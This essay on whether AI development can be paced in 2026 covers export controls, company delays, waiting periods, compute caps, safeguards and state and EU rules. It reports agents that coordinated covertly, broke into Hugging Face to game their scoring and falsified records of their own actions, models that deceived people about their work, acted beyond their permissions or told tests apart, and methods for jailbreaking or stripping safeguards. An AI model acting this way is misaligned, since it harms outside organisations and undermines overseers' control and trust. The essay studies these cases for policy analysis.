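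*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one, and a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Export controls did not cause the whole gap, since American companies also have far more money to spend. Nobody can observe how much compute China would have bought without the controls.

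Capability differs much less than compute does. Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times the compute does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold gap amounts to about nine months of growth. That roughly matches the 6-to-12-month lead Amodei describes, and it is well short of the few years he hoped in January that the controls would give democracies. The controls have probably slowed China, but only by months so far, and distillation has undone some of their effect.

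Local politics also affects the pace. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so most of these voters were probably not thinking about AI takeover. A company that loses a site can often build elsewhere, so the national effect is likely to be small until such refusals become much more common.

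Governments also speed up AI. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Some of the growth attributed to the technology's own momentum therefore depends on public help, which governments could reduce.

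Companies' strategies similarly affect the pace. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety.

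### The delays of 2026

Two of the leading companies held themselves back in 2026, OpenAI after things had gone wrong and Anthropic, by its own account, as a precaution. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model would have "critical" hacking abilities, a threshold in its own safety policy, and that it was slowing work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Astra evidence and the Hugging Face break-in, and described new work on monitoring, alignment and the security of the company's research computers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

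A second pause began in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, but Trump told reporters that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

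Three days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was also more deceptive about what it had done. It also acted without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

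Shelving a model's release doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company still has the model and what it learned from building it. OpenAI planned to improve the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after the model it replaced was due to be released.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety projects. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether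 Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, though moving so many staff does take labor away from frontier work.

No government ordered any of these delays, and the US president opposed slowing down. The delays show that people can choose the pace, at least for a few weeks, but they are poor evidence that political attention sets it. Pressure from lawmakers may have influenced the companies, but so may the embarrassment of the incidents, the risk of lawsuits and the companies' own safety policies, and outsiders can't separate these causes.

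### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project modelled how much Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the date when AI reaches dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

Anthropic makes up most of the six weeks because it didn't stop its research. Its staff and existing models can still look for better methods, and chips reserved for pretraining can run experiments or reinforcement learning. When pretraining begins in January, it will start with better methods and perhaps better chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the rates Epoch AI assumes, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 17% more from the same time and money.

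Competition limits how far a delay at one company can postpone the first dangerous model. Suppose one company would build such a model on 1 June and its nearest rival on 1 August. If the first company is delayed by six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives six weeks later. If it is delayed by a year, the first dangerous model arrives only two months later, because the rival still builds one on 1 August. A delay at a company that is already behind may make no difference.

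Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland measure different things: Amodei counts the weeks before pretraining starts, while Lifland counts the days before AI becomes dangerous. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic would lose less of its position than Amodei suggests, because it would recover most of the lost progress.

### What a speed limit would limit

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likes the idea of pacing but complains that no one knows what it means in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring.

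In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies and democratic governments would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. His November essay turned these steps into principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and licensed testers or government agencies would examine the model. The government could block its release, or even its internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

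His most specific proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length, because it applies again each time a stronger model could help build the next. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept in place throughout, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait also has little downside if AI does not speed up research much, so even people who doubt that speedup could accept the rule.

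*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting an input instead: the compute that companies use to advance capability. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capability, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would then limit the share of compute used for jobs that do. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to such research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute by more than three-quarters. The company could use the rest to serve paying customers or do safety research.

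The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for these measures and for wider ones.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by six weeks (Lifland) | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 (Lifland) | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
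| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | About a year | Rapid self-improvement |
| American slowdown without China (AI Futures Project) | At most a year or so | China catches up |
| International agreement (AI Futures Project) | Years, perhaps decades | Depends on the agreement |

All of these estimates come from one group that favours slowing down, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures for waiting periods are. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from how much of the research each measure restricts and how many developers it covers.

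Companies could get around any narrow limit. As Lorica notes, Anthropic has warned that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to look for better training methods while they waited. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capability research. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal tried to avoid this problem by making companies publish nearly everything they did with their required safety compute, so that a company secretly using it for capability research would be helping its competitors at its own expense.

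elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more later, when models contribute more of the work.

Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. His approach is attractive because it slows companies only when their safeguards fall behind. But it requires someone to judge how dangerous an unfinished model is, and companies would have strong reason to dispute that judgement. Auditors can count chips much more easily than measure risk, so a cap is probably the better rule to start with, even though it restricts some harmless research.

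### A pause, an international deal, or neither

Lifland thinks Amodei's plan would gain too little time. Amodei rejects a pause and expects that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

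These plans differ mainly on how much time the world needs. Domestic rules might provide an extra year or two, which Amodei hopes would be enough to make AI safe. If making AI safe takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China can help.

Such an agreement looks distant but not impossible. Condon reported that in September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate on safety, which is far short of agreeing to limit research. The Project also warns of "dark compute", chips that a country keeps outside the agreement. Similar concealment defeated the biological weapons convention. The Project recommends developing, before anyone signs a treaty, hardware that can verify how chips are used.

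Parrack argues that the United States can slow down even if China does not. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the shelved release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and their lead isn't worth much if the models can be stolen. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research. The United States, with nine units, could put the same amount into research and still have 8.5 units for everything else, 17 times what China has left.

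This argument depends on the compute lead, and therefore on export controls holding. It would also be weaker if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. Parrack considers both objections. The calculation still suggests that fear of China is a better reason for strict chip controls than for the fastest possible research at home.

The opposite view is that slowing down is either impossible or harmful. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the replies, including accusations that the companies wanted rules to protect themselves from competitors, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic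 governance of frontier AI, part II* answers the last complaint by calling for collective action among the companies and government measures to change their incentives. No company gains much by stopping alone, which explains why they want a law better than insincerity does. The suspicion about competitors is harder to dismiss, because established companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new ones.

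Slowing AI development also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI will bring such cures, more people will die with every year of delay, so delay is justified only if it reduces the chance of something worse.

Belrose's fear of a sudden leap after a pause is reasonable, and the AI Futures Project shares it. Companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be more than six times as large as the last one before it. An agreement that collapsed after several years might therefore lead to faster and more dangerous progress than it had prevented. That is a good reason to prefer a lasting slowdown to a complete stop that governments can't maintain.

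Another comment on StanislavKrym's post sets out the calculation for a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80% if that company continues at full speed and gets to powerful AI first, but 60% if a rival does. Stopping is then the worse choice unless it might persuade everyone else to slow down. If things would go well with a probability of 95% after everyone slowed down, stopping is better only if the chance of persuading the others exceeds 57%. A law that binds every company removes the need to rely on persuasion, and whether legislators pass one depends partly on whether they are paying attention.

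## Whether risk rises with capability whatever safeguards are in place

Even if no government could slow capability growth, policy attention might still lower the risk by improving safeguards. The strong reading can rule this out only with its last premise, that danger rises with capability however carefully people train, filter and monitor the models. Amodei's statement that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023 is a much weaker claim, and it can be checked fairly directly against tests and incidents from the two periods.

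### What models could do in 2023 and in 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 was ineffective at all three. In one exercise it pretended to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it, though the testers helped. Models of that year could already deceive people in small ways, but they couldn't do much with that. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, threatened several users in February 2023 but had no means of carrying out the threats.

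GPT-4 could also do some simple hacking. In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that it had broken into 11 of 15 small test websites with known kinds of flaw.

The targets in 2026 were much harder. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

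Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into a test network in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At that price, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of companies. But the test network had no security staff defending it, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

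The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency had expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. Some attackers were already using AI that way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. A few attacks succeeded, even though the group was using a public product with its safeguards on.

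The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 biology experts and students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 users scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2025 Anthropic ran a smaller trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

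However, writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025, 5.2% of those with AI help completed a full set of virology-related tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though again the differences could have been due to chance.

Those models are now more than a year old. In an October 2026 reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He was defending his company's record and gave no figures. Biological danger has probably risen since 2023, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

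### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence that models can now do harm against instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened. On 8 July OpenAI began a series of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. The company had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat.

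About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the scoring program.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Most joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. At least a fifth showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

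Wijk and colleagues also found that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. Tests of one agent at a time, including METR's time horizon, may therefore understate what many agents can do together.

The three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, and the company was still investigating when they left. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact confidential details. Their account is reliable enough about what the agents did, but it doesn't cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

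*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar but less severe cases, in which Claude models got into other people's systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search and found it only in August, seven months after it happened.

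AISI had its own incident while testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, which it had deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The same model did not do so in the other 34 runs of the same test.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress that configuration errors explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from that claim. The errors gave the models an opportunity to cause harm, but a better-aligned model would not have taken it. Better isolation would also have prevented the harm, even with the same models.

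Amodei's comparison between 2023 and 2026 therefore holds up well for hacking and for models acting against instructions. The Bing chatbot misbehaved too, but in 2023 a misbehaving model could do almost nothing.

### The case that risk follows capability

METR's review of Anthropic's safety case is the best evidence that safeguards have made little difference so far. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment because they probably lacked strong hidden abilities, training had probably not made them severely misaligned, and monitoring and security would probably limit the damage if it had.

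Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

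The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. That arrangement would be more likely to soften criticism than sharpen it, so the criticism deserves to be taken seriously.

If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, each stronger model removes some of the protection. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In its early 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) rated the risk very low but not negligible. By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But we can't tell from a few verbal ratings how fast the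 risk is growing.

The same post also describes a more ordinary failure, in which Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its chemical and biological *classifiers*, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. How well a safeguard works therefore depends partly on whether anyone checks that it covers what it should.

People also don't know how to measure some safeguards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. A November study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in an alignment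 test looked fake.

Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once people can download an equally capable open-weight model. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With that lag, if a closed model reached a dangerous level in January, its filters would keep that ability out of most people's hands until between May and August.

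Developers can train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this with further training. In 2023 researchers did so with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

All this makes it likely that risk will rise with capability if safeguards stay as they are. It doesn't establish that risk would rise with capability whatever the safeguards were, which is the premise the strong reading depends on. METR's reviewers assessed one company's protections in one summer and found them inadequate.

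### Measured effects of safeguards

Some safeguards have large effects in tests. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its classifiers against 10,000 computer-written *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only slightly more harmless requests. In the toy model, hazard would have to double more than four times to undo a cut of that size.

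People did better than the computer-written prompts. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got through all eight levels, and one of them found a single method that worked on every level. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours altogether.

AISI found a similar pattern in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. But they got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

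Training can also make models less likely to deceive their users or developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, reported that special training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising more often that it was being tested.

Another method may help with open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after extensive later training meant to restore it, and it performed about as well as before on other tasks. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

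These safeguards cost money, though apparently not much. In January, Amodei wrote that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Smaller margins and stronger competition might make a company less willing to pay that.

None of the figures measures the chance of a catastrophe. A filter that stops 95% of attempts may stop almost every amateur but hardly any patient experts, who are more dangerous. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that safeguards make no difference. AISI warns that its Zero Energy results don't describe models with their safeguards on. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has the same underlying ability as the version AISI tested, but its safeguards make it less dangerous in the hands of a criminal.

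Some safeguards are outside the model, so they also work against open-weight models. Companies can repair software before attackers find the flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more may depend largely on who gets it first and how quickly hospitals and water companies install software fixes.

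### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that harm depends mostly on how people deploy AI and on the institutions around it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

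"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Capability can rise quickly as methods improve while adoption stays slow, especially in places where mistakes are dangerous, such as hospitals and airlines, which want evidence that a product is safe. The paper also distinguishes capability from power, the ability to affect the world. A very capable system has little power if people limit what it can reach and watch what it does.

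On misuse, they argue that a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why, and the model has only the text. They would therefore put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and intrusion-detection software. They oppose restricting who may have powerful models, because that would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure could harm everybody.

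This view contradicts the strong reading. If institutions determine most of the harm, political attention to them matters a great deal, even if nobody can affect the pace of invention.

Critics mostly dispute its assumption about time. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in July 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that people were adopting AI unusually fast, often without waiting for their institutions' permission, and that it expected AI to speed up its own development. In a joint statement in November 2025, members of the two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment was unsolved. They still disagreed about how soon to expect strong AGI.

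The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the normal-technology view because the agents did their damage inside a developer's own test, where slow adoption by hospitals and airlines offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary security measures, would have stopped them. The incident supports their advice but weakens their reassurance about how much time there is to follow it, since a developer uses its models before anyone else has a chance to be cautious.

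### Three sets of rules and what they changed

Political attention has produced three main sets of rules on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws that apply to the largest developers of frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

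| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report to a new state office | Assess and reduce risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation; in most cases, use outside evaluators; report to the EU's AI Office |
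| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

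The American laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Neither sets a maximum level of risk for releasing a model. New York's legislature had passed a version of RAISE that banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban. Companies that sign the EU Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they largely write the criteria themselves.

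It is hard to tell whether these rules have made companies behave more safely. Most of the leading developers had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit in 2024, so having a framework is little evidence that the rules changed a company's behavior. RAISE hasn't taken effect yet. Four companies let METR examine the risk from AI agents inside their operations for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but SB 53 did not require them to.

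Anthropic's record suggests that a disclosure law can lead a company to promise less. SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking its published framework, so its lawyers have a good reason to keep firm promises out of that framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its safety policy, with no binding rules on internal use of its models. He also complained that the third version of the safety policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz recounts.

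The same liability lets outsiders accuse a developer of breaking the law, when previously they could only have accused it of breaking a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may be too narrow for the events of 2026. It covers a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, but the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers and Cotra might well disagree about whether that happened in July.

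Policy attention has led to laws, which have produced documents, reporting duties and some legal exposure. There is little evidence so far that these laws have reduced the danger, perhaps because they are weak or because they are new.

### From incidents back to attention

Incidents changed practice faster than the laws did. OpenAI announced its August slowdown about five weeks after the break-in, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety. AISI stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests.

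Governments acted too. The White House Accord came about eleven weeks after the break-in, and on 12 October the British government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused these steps, because AI was also advancing quickly and many people were already calling for action.

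Risk and policy attention therefore affect each other. More capable models cause incidents, incidents attract attention, and attention leads to safeguards that may prevent the next incident. If the safeguards work, there are fewer incidents and people lose interest, perhaps while the models are still becoming more dangerous.

A system like this can handle problems that start small and give people time to react. It does much worse if the first visible failure is a catastrophe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the break-in a major warning shot and worries that it might be the last one. Later models may be better at hiding what they do.

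How much people learn from a warning also depends on who investigates it. METR has called for independent inquiries into whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Without one, a government may respond to what the newspapers reported and fail to address the cause.

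### When attention makes things worse

Attention can also increase risk. Amodei says the alarm of 2023 and 2024 did this to some extent, because it provoked a backlash that left the issue polarised and gridlocked. He adds that regulation often backfires, especially when the technology is changing quickly.

The backlash is now well funded. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. This may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

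Attention at the wrong moment can also lead legislators to replace existing rules with weaker ones. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it contained some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing. A Congress eager to be seen doing something about AI might have passed it, leaving the public less protected than before.

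Even safety testing can cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's four cases and AISI's nine runs all happened during tests of hacking ability, and the Anthropic and AISI tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards off. Governments and companies need these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. But if political pressure leads to more tests without better isolation, the testing will cause some of the next incidents.
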